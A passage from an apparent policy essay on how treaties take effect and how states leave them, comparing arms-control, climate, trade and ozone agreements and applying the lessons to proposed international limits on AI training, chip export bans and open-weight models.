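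The environmental treaties are a weak guide here because many required little of their members, and an outsider that ignored them gained no decisive advantage. A finding that stricter wording hardly reduced ratifications is little evidence of how states would respond to a treaty that required them to give up a technology they consider vital.

In all of these experiments the threshold was a number of participants, and in most of them one missing player mattered as much as any other. Among rival powers, it matters much more which state is missing. Before choosing a number, drafters can identify which group of states it would allow to stay out that would worry members most, and ask whether each government they need would still ratify without that group. If one would not, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 states may make no difference, and the clause has to cover those outsiders by name or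 by share.

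## Planning for the wait before the treaty takes effect

Even a well-chosen threshold takes time to meet. Counting from adoption, the Paris Agreement took under eleven months to enter into force and the Kyoto Protocol took seven years and two months. The test-ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years. The drafters set periods of 30, 90 and 180 days respectively between meeting the threshold and entry into force, but most of each wait depended on how soon governments joined.

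A long wait can do damage. The Kyoto Protocol had been in force for less than three years when its emission limits, which covered 2008 to 2012, began to apply. States may also hurry to do what a treaty will soon forbid. France and China both finished a series of nuclear tests in 1996, months before they signed the test ban. Because AI capabilities change within months, even the Paris Agreement's wait would be long for an AI treaty. Drafters therefore have to decide which duties apply before the treaty takes effect, and what happens if it never does.

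### What signing commits a state to

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified the treaty has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed".

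It takes much more to defeat a treaty's purpose than to break its rules. If a treaty will limit each state to 100 missiles, a signatory with 150 does not have to dismantle any before the treaty takes effect. Even building a few more might be lawful, because the state could still get down to 100 later. The duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose matters most for acts that a state cannot reverse, such as a nuclear test, since the state keeps what it learned from the explosion. Publishing an open-weight model shortly before an AI treaty took effect would be similar, because nobody could recall the copies.

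The duty is also easy to escape. In May 2002 the United States told the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to join the Rome Statute, which it had signed in 2000, and that it therefore had no legal obligations from its signature. A state that has ratified could instead argue that the treaty's entry into force has been unduly delayed. The Vienna Convention does not define undue delay, but a state would have a strong case after thirty years.

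Article 18 also does not apply to states that never signed. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the test ban, have carried out every confirmed nuclear test since it opened for signature. This does not prove that signing restrained the others, since most signatories had no plans to test.

Still, the duty gives governments a legal basis for complaint. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020. This was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China called the accusation "completely groundless".

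### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Drafters who want more than this can use provisional application, under which states agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops international law, says in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) that states commonly use it because the matter is urgent or because they want to build trust before the treaty takes full effect.

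Despite its name, provisional application normally creates binding obligations. A state that breaks them is responsible under international law and cannot use its own legislation as an excuse, unless the states agreed beforehand that domestic law could limit the obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority owners of the oil company Yukos. A Dutch court set the award aside in 2016, but an appeal court restored it in 2020.

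The weakness is that a state can leave easily. Unless the states agree otherwise, a government can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission decided against a standard notice period, partly because there was too little practice to base one on, but drafters can set one in the treaty.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments negotiated in 1947, operated provisionally for almost half a century. To enter into force fully, it needed acceptance by governments with 85 per cent of the group's external trade. An annex to *GATT 1947* (1947) lists each country's share. The United States and Britain each had about a fifth, so either could have blocked full entry into force.

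Eight governments, including both of these, avoided the problem by signing a separate protocol. Under it, as published by the WTO, they applied Parts I and III of the agreement from 1 January 1948. These parts contained the tariff cuts and the rule against favouring one member over another. The governments applied Part II, which covered most other trade barriers, only as far as their existing laws allowed. Other countries joined on similar terms.

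The exception for existing laws let President Truman apply the agreement without asking Congress to change any legislation. It also let members keep older laws that broke the rules. For three decades the United States imposed duties on subsidised imports without first showing that the imports harmed an American industry, although Part II required this.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade never met its threshold for entry into force. Once it was working provisionally, governments had little reason to accept it permanently, and Haiti was the only lasting exception before the WTO took over in 1995. Any drafter who uses provisional application to prepare for full entry into force faces the same risk, since it can remove the pressure to ratify.

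GATT also gave members a reason to stay that a treaty restricting a technology might lack. They could leave on sixty days' notice, but a country that left risked losing the lower tariffs its exporters enjoyed. A government that stopped applying limits on AI would lose the benefit of other countries' restraint only if those countries dropped their own limits in response. A longer notice period would at least give them time to prepare.

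Provisional application therefore suits states that are willing to accept a treaty but need time to ratify it. It does not help when a blocking state opposes the treaty. Some governments cannot use it because their constitutions bar them from applying a treaty before parliament approves it.

### What the test ban has built while waiting

The test-ban treaty's drafters did not provide for provisional application of the ban, but its signatories passed a resolution on 19 November 1996 that set up a Preparatory Commission to get the inspection and monitoring system ready. The commission's secretariat started work in Vienna four months later and has been preparing for entry into force since then.

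Its main achievement is a worldwide monitoring network that uses seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and radioactivity sensors. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of the 16 planned laboratories were certified at the end of 2025. The newest station is in China, which has not ratified the treaty. The network detected all six North Korean tests, and governments also use its data for tsunami warnings.

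Such a long preparation has drawbacks. Some equipment has outlived its design life, and member states have approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase, even for inflation. Of the 89 countries that host stations or laboratories, only 42 have an agreement in force that settles matters such as customs duties on spare parts. The others can still host stations, but their support depends on less formal arrangements.

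By 2025, the states that support the CTBT had also held fourteen conferences on bringing it into force. A draft declaration for the most recent conference proposed legal advice, regional seminars and volunteer coordinators to encourage ratification. Such help is useful to small governments that support the treaty but lack the staff to ratify it. It is unlikely to persuade the nine states blocking the treaty, and the draft expressed regret at the lack of progress among them "for many years".

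Nuclear testing has almost stopped. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The treaty does not fully explain the decline, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all carried out their last tests by 1992, before the negotiations began. France and China stopped as the talks were ending, which is better evidence of the treaty's influence. Since then, the monitoring network has made secret testing riskier, and the treaty's wide membership has probably made an open test more politically damaging.

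### The inspections that cannot happen

The alleged Chinese test shows a remaining gap in verification. CTBTO (2026) reported that its stations recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, near the Lop Nur test site at the time of the alleged test. The network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause.

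Other evidence did not settle the matter. Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal consistent with an explosion but said an earthquake could produce a similar one. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. The United States says China hid the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In rock like Lop Nur's, such a cavity could make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 200-tonne explosion might register as 5 to 10 tonnes.

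If the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) were in force with China as a party, another party could request an inspection. According to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, an Executive Council would have 96 hours to act on the request, and 30 of its 51 members would have to approve it. The council does not exist yet, so the secretariat can train inspectors but cannot send them to a suspected test site. At the end of 2025, the secretariat was preparing a large practice inspection in Namibia for 2026, the first on that scale since 2014.

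Inspectors need to arrive soon after a suspected nuclear test because some of the most useful evidence disappears. Underground nuclear explosions produce argon-37, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 35 days. The United States made its accusation public more than five and a half years after the alleged test, when almost none of the gas would have been left. Inspectors would therefore have trouble resolving this dispute even if the treaty entered into force tomorrow.

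The uncertainty has helped put pressure on the countries' voluntary moratoria on testing. On 30 October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Experts interviewed for a Defense News article (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow if the United States carried out a full nuclear test.

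By September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive nuclear testing that year, according to the Arms Control Association, though the association's director believed the White House was still exploring its options. NNSA (2026), the agency that manages the American nuclear arsenal, announced that the United States had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The following week, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that Washington was pressing for reciprocal nuclear site visits with China.

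Voluntary visits could provide some of what the treaty's inspections would. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The three governments could do this without waiting for the other holdouts. But the host must agree to the time and place of each visit, so the sites that raise the most suspicion are the least likely to be visited.

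### Writing a way out into the clause

A treaty can include a provision for resolving the deadlock if a blocking state refuses to ratify. Like the rest of the entry-into-force clause, this provision takes legal effect when the treaty is adopted.

The treaty could empower a conference to lower the threshold for entry into force, as Ramaker's rejected draft of the test ban did. But a state may have ratified only because the original clause kept the treaty from taking effect until a rival joined too. If the conference dropped the rival from the list of required states, the treaty would bind the first state but not its rival. Letting such a state defer its obligations, as Ramaker proposed, would protect it but weaken the treaty.

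Another option is a lower threshold that applies automatically after a set date. States then know the terms when they ratify and don't need a vote to lower the threshold. But a government that would benefit from staying out may wait for the date, as some players seem to have done in the two-step experiment by Gerber and colleagues.

The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 1994 combined the two. It had one threshold for full entry into force and a lower one for provisional entry into force. If states missed both, those that had joined could meet and decide to start the agreement among themselves. They did so from January 1997. The agreement never fully entered into force, but governments extended it several times, and the International Law Commission notes that Guatemala, Mexico, Nigeria and Poland joined during the extensions.

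A third option is to let each state waive the threshold for itself. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, set conditions about as strict as the test ban's. Every eligible state in the region had to ratify, and outside powers, including all the nuclear-weapon states, had to ratify two additional protocols. But any state could waive these conditions when it ratified, and the treaty then took effect among the states that had done so. Eleven states had waived them by 1969. Brazil ratified in 1968 but kept the conditions until 1994, so it did not have to commit itself before its rival Argentina did. Cuba, the last state in the region to ratify, did so in 2002, so without the waiver the treaty would not have taken effect for at least 35 years.

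A waiver works well when restraint is useful even if some neighbours stay out. It would be worth much less in a weakest-link problem.

### Replacing the Trans-Pacific Partnership

If the treaty's text offers no solution, the willing states can negotiate a new treaty. Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement, on 4 February 2016. After the United States left, the other eleven negotiated a new agreement.

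For the first two years, the TPP could enter into force only if all twelve signatories ratified it. As a fallback, six would be enough after that, provided they had produced at least 85 per cent of the twelve countries' combined GDP in 2013. Any country with more than 15 per cent could therefore block the treaty by not ratifying it, which gave a veto to both the United States, with about 60 per cent, and Japan, with about 18 per cent.

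President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 23 January 2017. A week later his administration notified the other countries that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had no legal obligations from its signature, as Article 18 allows. The other eleven countries had only about 40 per cent of the combined GDP, less than half of what they needed. The fallback had halved the number of countries required, but they could not meet its GDP condition without the United States.

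| Agreement | Threshold | Possible without the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, first two years | All 12 signatories | No |
| TPP, after two years | 6 signatories with 85% of the group's 2013 GDP | No: the other 11 had about 40% |
| Successor agreement | 6 signatories, or half of them if that is fewer | Yes |

The eleven signed a successor, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, on 8 March 2018. They kept most of the original text and suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, such as longer protection for some copyrights and patents. Its threshold for entry into force had no GDP condition. On 31 October 2018, Australia became the sixth country to ratify, and the agreement entered into force sixty days later, less than ten months after signature. Brunei, the last of the eleven, joined in July 2023.

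Dropping the GDP condition mattered even without the United States, because requiring 85 per cent of the eleven countries' combined GDP would have given Japan and Canada a veto each. Canada's support was uncertain at the time. In November 2017 its prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had stayed away from a meeting where leaders were due to endorse the new agreement.

The eleven could go ahead because a trade agreement gives its main benefits to members. American exporters did not get the lower tariffs, and the members still gained from trading with one another. The states that have ratified the test ban could also conclude a new agreement, or agree under Article 25 to apply the existing treaty provisionally among themselves. They could then set up an Executive Council and inspect one another, but few of them are suspected of testing. They might also lose the cooperation of China, Russia and the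 United States, which help pay for the present monitoring network and host many of its stations.

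## Dealing with states that stay out or leave

Once a treaty is in force, its participation threshold normally has no further effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention (United Nations, 1980), a multilateral treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise. Article 55 covers only the number of parties, but losing a named state or a required share does not automatically end a treaty either, because Article 42 allows a treaty to end only on grounds in its own text or in the Vienna Convention.

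The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, on which the Vienna Convention is based, explains this choice. The Commission reasoned that a threshold concerns only the start of a treaty, and that negotiators who wanted a permanent minimum could easily have written one. Some treaties that needed very few parties to start also set a minimum for continuing, but those that needed ten or twenty did not regularly do so. Parties that don't want to continue with fewer members can agree to end the treaty, or leave one by one.

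This weakens the protection that a threshold gives. A state that ratified only because its rival had to ratify too stays bound if the rival later leaves, at least until it can withdraw too. In the ten-state game, a threshold of ten makes every state join, but once the treaty is in force, a member that leaves gets 9 instead of 6 if the other nine carry on. The treaty therefore needs something other than the threshold to keep members from leaving.

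### Leaving Kyoto and Paris

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2012, a year after giving notice. Its emissions were far above its limit, but it never had to buy credits to cover the excess because it left about two weeks before the first period of limits ended. The industrialised countries that remained had produced about 60 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions, still more than the 55 per cent required for the protocol to enter into force. If Russia had also left, the share would have fallen to about 43 per cent, but the protocol would have stayed in force.

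The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It first gave notice on 4 November 2019, the earliest date the agreement allowed, left a year later and rejoined in February 2021. President Trump announced a second withdrawal on the first day of his second term, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The BBC's *What is the Paris agreement and why does 1.5C matter?* lists Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only other countries outside the agreement. The remaining parties still account for about four-fifths of world emissions, based on the figures used for the original entry-into-force threshold.

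The Paris Agreement is therefore legally secure, but it achieves less. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme concluded that the American departure could lead to considerably more warming (Nieuws.nl, *VN-rapport*, 2026). Other governments have not followed the United States out, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). But by September 2025, seven months after the deadline, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the new emission plans that the agreement requires.

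Leaving a treaty does not always end a state's duties on the subject. JURIST's *US withdrawal from Paris Climate Agreement sets disturbing precedent* cites a 2025 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, under which the United States still has legal obligations on climate change. States that left an AI treaty would probably have no comparable duties, because no established body of international law limits AI development.

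### Treaties that end when too many leave

Drafters can reject the default rule. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) needed 20 ratifications or accessions to enter into force (Article XIII), and it ends if withdrawals leave fewer than 16 parties (Article XV). Because the second number is lower, a few early withdrawals could not have ended the convention. It now has more than 150 parties, so Article XV is unlikely ever to end it.

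Such a minimum matters much more when it is set as a share. If the parties together hold C per cent of the total and the treaty ends when their share falls below F per cent, any party holding more than C − F per cent can end the treaty by leaving. The OECD's tax convention would give the United States this power permanently. A minimum share assures each member that it will not stay bound after the others have left, but for as long as the treaty lasts, it also lets a large state demand concessions by threatening to leave.

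The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of battle fleets, had a stricter rule. The same five powers signed it in 1922, on the same day as the failed agreement on submarines and gas. Any one of them could end it for all five by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended at the end of 1936. The rule meant that no power had to restrain its fleet while another was free to build, but it also let one government remove the limits on everyone.

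### Montreal's ban on trade with outsiders

A treaty can also put states that stay out at a disadvantage. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol does this by restricting trade with non-parties. Parties could not import the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties from 1990, or export to them from 1993. They also agreed to stop importing certain products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol cans, and to discourage the export of technology for making the chemicals. Non-parties that could show they were following the rules were exempt.

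The ban prevented a chemical company from moving its factory to a country outside the protocol and selling the output back to the parties. It also meant that a government that stayed out could not keep its usual customers and suppliers.

The ten-state game shows how such a ban interacts with a threshold. Suppose each member refuses to trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5 for each member and, for simplicity, doesn't affect the members' payoffs. The table gives one state's payoffs by the number of other states in the treaty.

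| Other members | If it stays out | If it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6 |

With few members, the ban is too weak to attract anyone. Once seven states have joined, each of the others does better by joining too, and once all ten are in, none wants to leave. A threshold of eight would therefore give the treaty enough members at the start for the ban to draw in the other two and keep all ten in. The Montreal Protocol started from a similar position, because its first parties accounted for more than four-fifths of consumption, so an outsider stood to lose most of its market.

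By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, but it is hard to say how much the trade ban contributed. The usual example of its influence is South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods. South Korea joined in February 1992, before the parties began to refuse products containing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but both had asked for money, and in 1990 the parties had agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Substitutes were also becoming cheaper.

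The parties hardly had to use the ban against a major country, which is consistent with the threat having worked, but also with most countries being willing to join without it. The Kigali Amendment offers little evidence yet because its ban on trade with non-parties does not begin until 2033. That ban also had its own threshold of 70 ratifications, compared with 20 for the rest of the amendment. If it has already influenced governments, as the study of collective reciprocity would suggest, it can only be because they expect it to take effect.

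### Withholding chips

Governments could use trade in a similar way to enforce limits on AI, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligent AI, includes trade restrictions in its draft treaties. The web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties.

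The draft presumes that chip sales between parties will be approved, but it makes no such presumption for sales of chip-making machines, even between parties. Whoever approves a machine sale would have to weigh the risk that the buyer will later leave the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol could hurt non-parties by closing export markets to them, whereas a ban on selling them chips would work only as long as the parties controlled the supply. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were all parties, most other countries would have nowhere else to buy the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. China makes AI chips of its own, so the ban would put less pressure on it than on, say, Brazil. Companies in the party states would also lose some customers under a chip ban, while Montreal's ban protected companies from outside competitors.

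Outsiders would also keep the chips they already had, and the number they would need to train a model depends on its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's fuller version of the draft, bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. It gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia. At that price, 1,000 chips cost about $31 million. Running at half their rated speed, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. A model that needed a hundred times as many operations would take them more than six years.

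A chip ban could therefore keep a small outsider from training the largest models but not from exceeding the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued outside the treaty, after about four years the same 1,000 chips could train in 23 days a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Progress might be slower if the parties stopped their own research, as the draft requires, but non-parties would have no duty to stop theirs.

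Besides trade measures, MIRI's drafts allow parties to impose sanctions on a non-party that tries to develop superintelligence and, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack its facilities. The parties would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, but this promise would not bind the attacked country, because a treaty cannot create obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The drafts base the right to attack on self-defence under the UN Charter, but many governments and lawyers deny that this covers a threat that is still developing. A government might join for fear of such an attack, but the threat could also convince it that it needs powerful AI to protect itself.

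### When an outsider publishes a model

A customs service can stop a crate of chips, but not an open-weight model, which is a file. If a developer in one non-party state publishes such a model, people everywhere can copy it, including in the states that accepted the treaty's limits. Later pressure on the non-party state cannot undo the release. The outsider's decision therefore affects the parties directly, much as in the weakest-link game.

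The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a milder version of this problem. They considered a ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. Inspectors can find the gas in a refrigerator but can learn little from a clean circuit board about how it was made. Software and other products made with a prohibited AI model would be at least as hard to identify.

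Some of the most capable developers outside the United States publish their models as a strategy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek in China mainly release open-weight models, and that Mistral in France has recommitted to doing so. France sees openness as a way to gain more control over its own AI through international partnerships. A country with a modest share of the world's chips can therefore still matter to a treaty because of the models its companies publish.

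There are four main replies to this worry. One is that a developer must train a model before publishing it, so a chip ban limits what outsiders can release. This is a good argument for frontier models, but it is weaker for models just above the treaty's limit, which 1,000 chips can train in weeks.

A lead over outsiders would give the parties time to bring them in, but it would not make them harmless, because an outsider that kept working after the parties stopped would catch up and then pass them. American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the estimate that Finke uses. If both countries stopped, Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

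States outside the treaty might also stop publishing model weights as their models improved. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that governments may encourage open weights up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. The parties would then not have to deal with widespread copies of those models, but a non-party would have a powerful model that nobody else could examine.

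Parties can still regulate use at home, whatever outsiders publish. They could forbid companies to offer a foreign model, and they could check what large data centres are running. That would probably work against uses that need many copies at once, such as automating AI research. It would do much less to stop someone who needs only one copy, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times MIRI's proposed limit, yet it can run on a single data-centre chip. MIRI's drafts leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside the monitoring system.

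Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which they say "would require more invasive measures". A non-party that released a single dangerous model could force these measures on governments that had kept to every limit.

Montreal's method carries over to AI only in part. Trade restrictions can make it slower and more expensive for outsiders to train models, and the prospect of getting chips may persuade some of them to join. If an outsider publishes a dangerous model, the restrictions could still limit what it trains next, but not the spread of the published model. An AI treaty therefore depends more than Montreal did on which states are in it from the start, especially those that could train a model above the limit and might publish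 it.

### How much notice a leaver must give

A party that leaves becomes a non-party with the experience, staff and perhaps the chips of a leading AI country. Most arms control treaties, including the test ban, allow withdrawal only for "extraordinary events", but in practice each state judges for itself what counts. The required notice period varies widely.

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
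|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| START I, on American and Soviet nuclear forces | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | Not in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict |
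| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| MIRI's drafts for AI | 12 months | Extraordinary events; the leaver gives up its AI chips |

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in training, while some states that are far less capable in AI remain outside. The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which one of these outsiders acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to act at about the time the outsider was ready.

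On this view, a long notice period is dangerous because it holds the parties back while an outsider overtakes them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 partly because of threats from outside the treaty. Russia was the other main party, but President Bush said the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, which were not bound by it.

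The four-month notice period depends on assumptions that may not hold. Finke notes that construction could become faster, and that the parties might prevent or foresee an outsider's growth if they monitored computing power on a large scale. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. The proposal also leaves the parties' own data centres intact, so if one party gave notice, the others might do the same at once to avoid falling behind. All of them could then be free to race four months later.

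MIRI's rule addresses a different danger, the departing state itself. During the twelve months, that state must hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It must also help the other parties confirm that it will be unable to train dangerous systems after it leaves. A state could not withdraw to keep up with an outsider, because it would leave without the means to compete. In MIRI's scheme, the parties deal with a dangerous outsider by cutting off its supplies or attacking its facilities.

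A government that leaves to build more powerful AI has no reason to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues concede this weakness and cite North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its programme despite sanctions. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal as valid.

Enforcement would be even harder against the United States or China. In the version by Scher and colleagues, these two countries are the first members of the Executive Council, which must agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice. If either country withdrew, it would remain a party during its one-year notice period and could veto an inspection of its own facilities unless the others removed it from the council. The web version requires only a majority of a 15-member council, which avoids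 that veto but gives the two countries less control over a treaty that cannot work without them.

Scher and colleagues also describe ways to make the rule depend less on the cooperation of the state that leaves. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could place important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left the treaty. Their draft requires none of these measures, and some would need further technical work. They would also demand a lot of governments, since each would be giving a rival the power to shut down part of its economy.

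Drafters also need to decide on what terms a state can return. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, three and a half months after leaving. If an AI treaty made re-entry equally easy, a state could leave, train a model above the limit and rejoin while still holding the model. MIRI's rule would prevent this if the departing state really gave up its chips. A treaty with a four-month notice period and no duty to give up chips would need to require a returning state to destroy any models it had trained while outside, or to declare them and lock them away.

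## What AI treaties and drafts say about taking effect

MIRI's two drafts explain in detail how a state would leave an AI treaty, but neither has a clause on when the treaty would take effect. The AI texts that do have such a clause set a low threshold. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, needs five ratifications to take effect. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on large AI models that would take effect after only two ratifications.

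| Text | Who must ratify | Wait after that | What begins on the start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Five signatories, at least three of them Council members | 3 months | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Miotti's draft | Any two states | 60 days | Ban on models above the limit; one year until the first review of the limit |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No clause | No clause | 120 days to declare larger groups of chips; three years until a review |
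| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | No clause | No clause | The same two deadlines |

### Why the European convention has only one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. According to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024), it takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification. The EU had ratified the convention at a ministerial meeting in Moldova on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Even if four more signatories had ratified on 23 October, the convention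 could not have entered into force before 2027. By comparison, the Rome Statute reached 60 ratifications in less than four years.

Fewer countries can supply the missing ratifications than the Council's size suggests, though no single state is blocking the convention. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. All 27 EU countries are members, but none has signed, because they take part through the EU. That leaves 19 members that could provide those three, and 15 of them have signed. If the EU's ratification had counted once for each of its member states, it would have met the threshold on its own.

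The rest of the delay probably comes from domestic law. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and declared, when it ratified the convention, that it would use the act to apply the convention to private companies. Few other signatories have a comparable law. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify but gave itself until the end of 2026 to draft the legislation it needs. Ten of the 15 Council members that have signed are candidates for EU membership or, like Norway, adopt much of EU law through the European Economic Area, so they have reason to settle their national rules on the EU's model first. Seven of the 15 signed only in 2025 or 2026.

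Governments also have little reason to ratify quickly. The convention lets each party decide how to cover private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". A government can follow these principles without ratifying, and it loses nothing if others ratify first. A low threshold prevents any one state from delaying a treaty, but it does not make ratification more attractive.

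The EU, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring the convention into force without the United States or Britain. China can join only after that, and only if the Council invites it. Starting without major countries is tolerable in a human rights treaty, because people benefit from their own government's restraint whatever other countries do. But a limit on training powerful AI achieves little if the countries that train it stay out.

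### A ban that any two states could start

Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the same limit that MIRI later chose. Under Article XIII, the treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. For states that ratify later, it would take effect 30 days after they deposit their ratifications. The draft takes some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required 43 and 65 ratifications, but it does not explain why it requires only two.

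Such a low number would let two governments start early on the parts that don't need a rival's consent, such as a hotline, emergency plans and talks on a monitoring agency. But neither the United States nor China could use the clause to make its own restraint depend on the other's. If Iceland and Uruguay had already ratified the treaty, it would bind the United States 30 days after it joined, with or without China. American ratification would bring the treaty into force if only Iceland had ratified before. A president who wanted China bound at the same time would have to delay depositing the American ratification and arrange a joint deposit, as the two countries did for the Paris Agreement.

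Small states would have little reason to go first either. In the ten-state game, each member of a two-state treaty would net −2. Miotti's ban would also be burdensome in practice because it covers use as well as development. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The first two parties would have to stop their residents from using most leading models while the companies that make them kept operating elsewhere.

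The wording also needs repair. Article XIII lets states join by ratification, acceptance, approval or accession, but the threshold counts only instruments of ratification. Read literally, it would leave out states that join by acceptance or approval, even though these have the same legal effect as ratification. Some governments prefer them, as when Japan accepted the Kyoto Protocol and China approved it.

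### Two drafts without a start date

None of the fifteen articles in the draft by Scher and colleagues covers entry into force. If governments signed it as it stands, then under the Vienna Convention's default rule it would take effect only after every negotiating state had consented to be bound.

Whether the default matters depends on who negotiates the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later. If only those two negotiated it, the default would work like a named-state clause covering both. That fits the notes by Scher and colleagues, which say that no agreement would be viable unless both countries were parties. If Britain, India and Japan also negotiated it, any one of them could keep the treaty from taking effect.

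The rest of the draft assumes that both countries have joined. Both sit on the Executive Council, and inspectors from both must approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. But a council seat does not make a country a party. If the treaty took effect without China, the remaining parties could not approve an inspection or a training run in that range under the rules as written. Adding a sentence that requires both countries to ratify before the treaty takes effect would prevent this.

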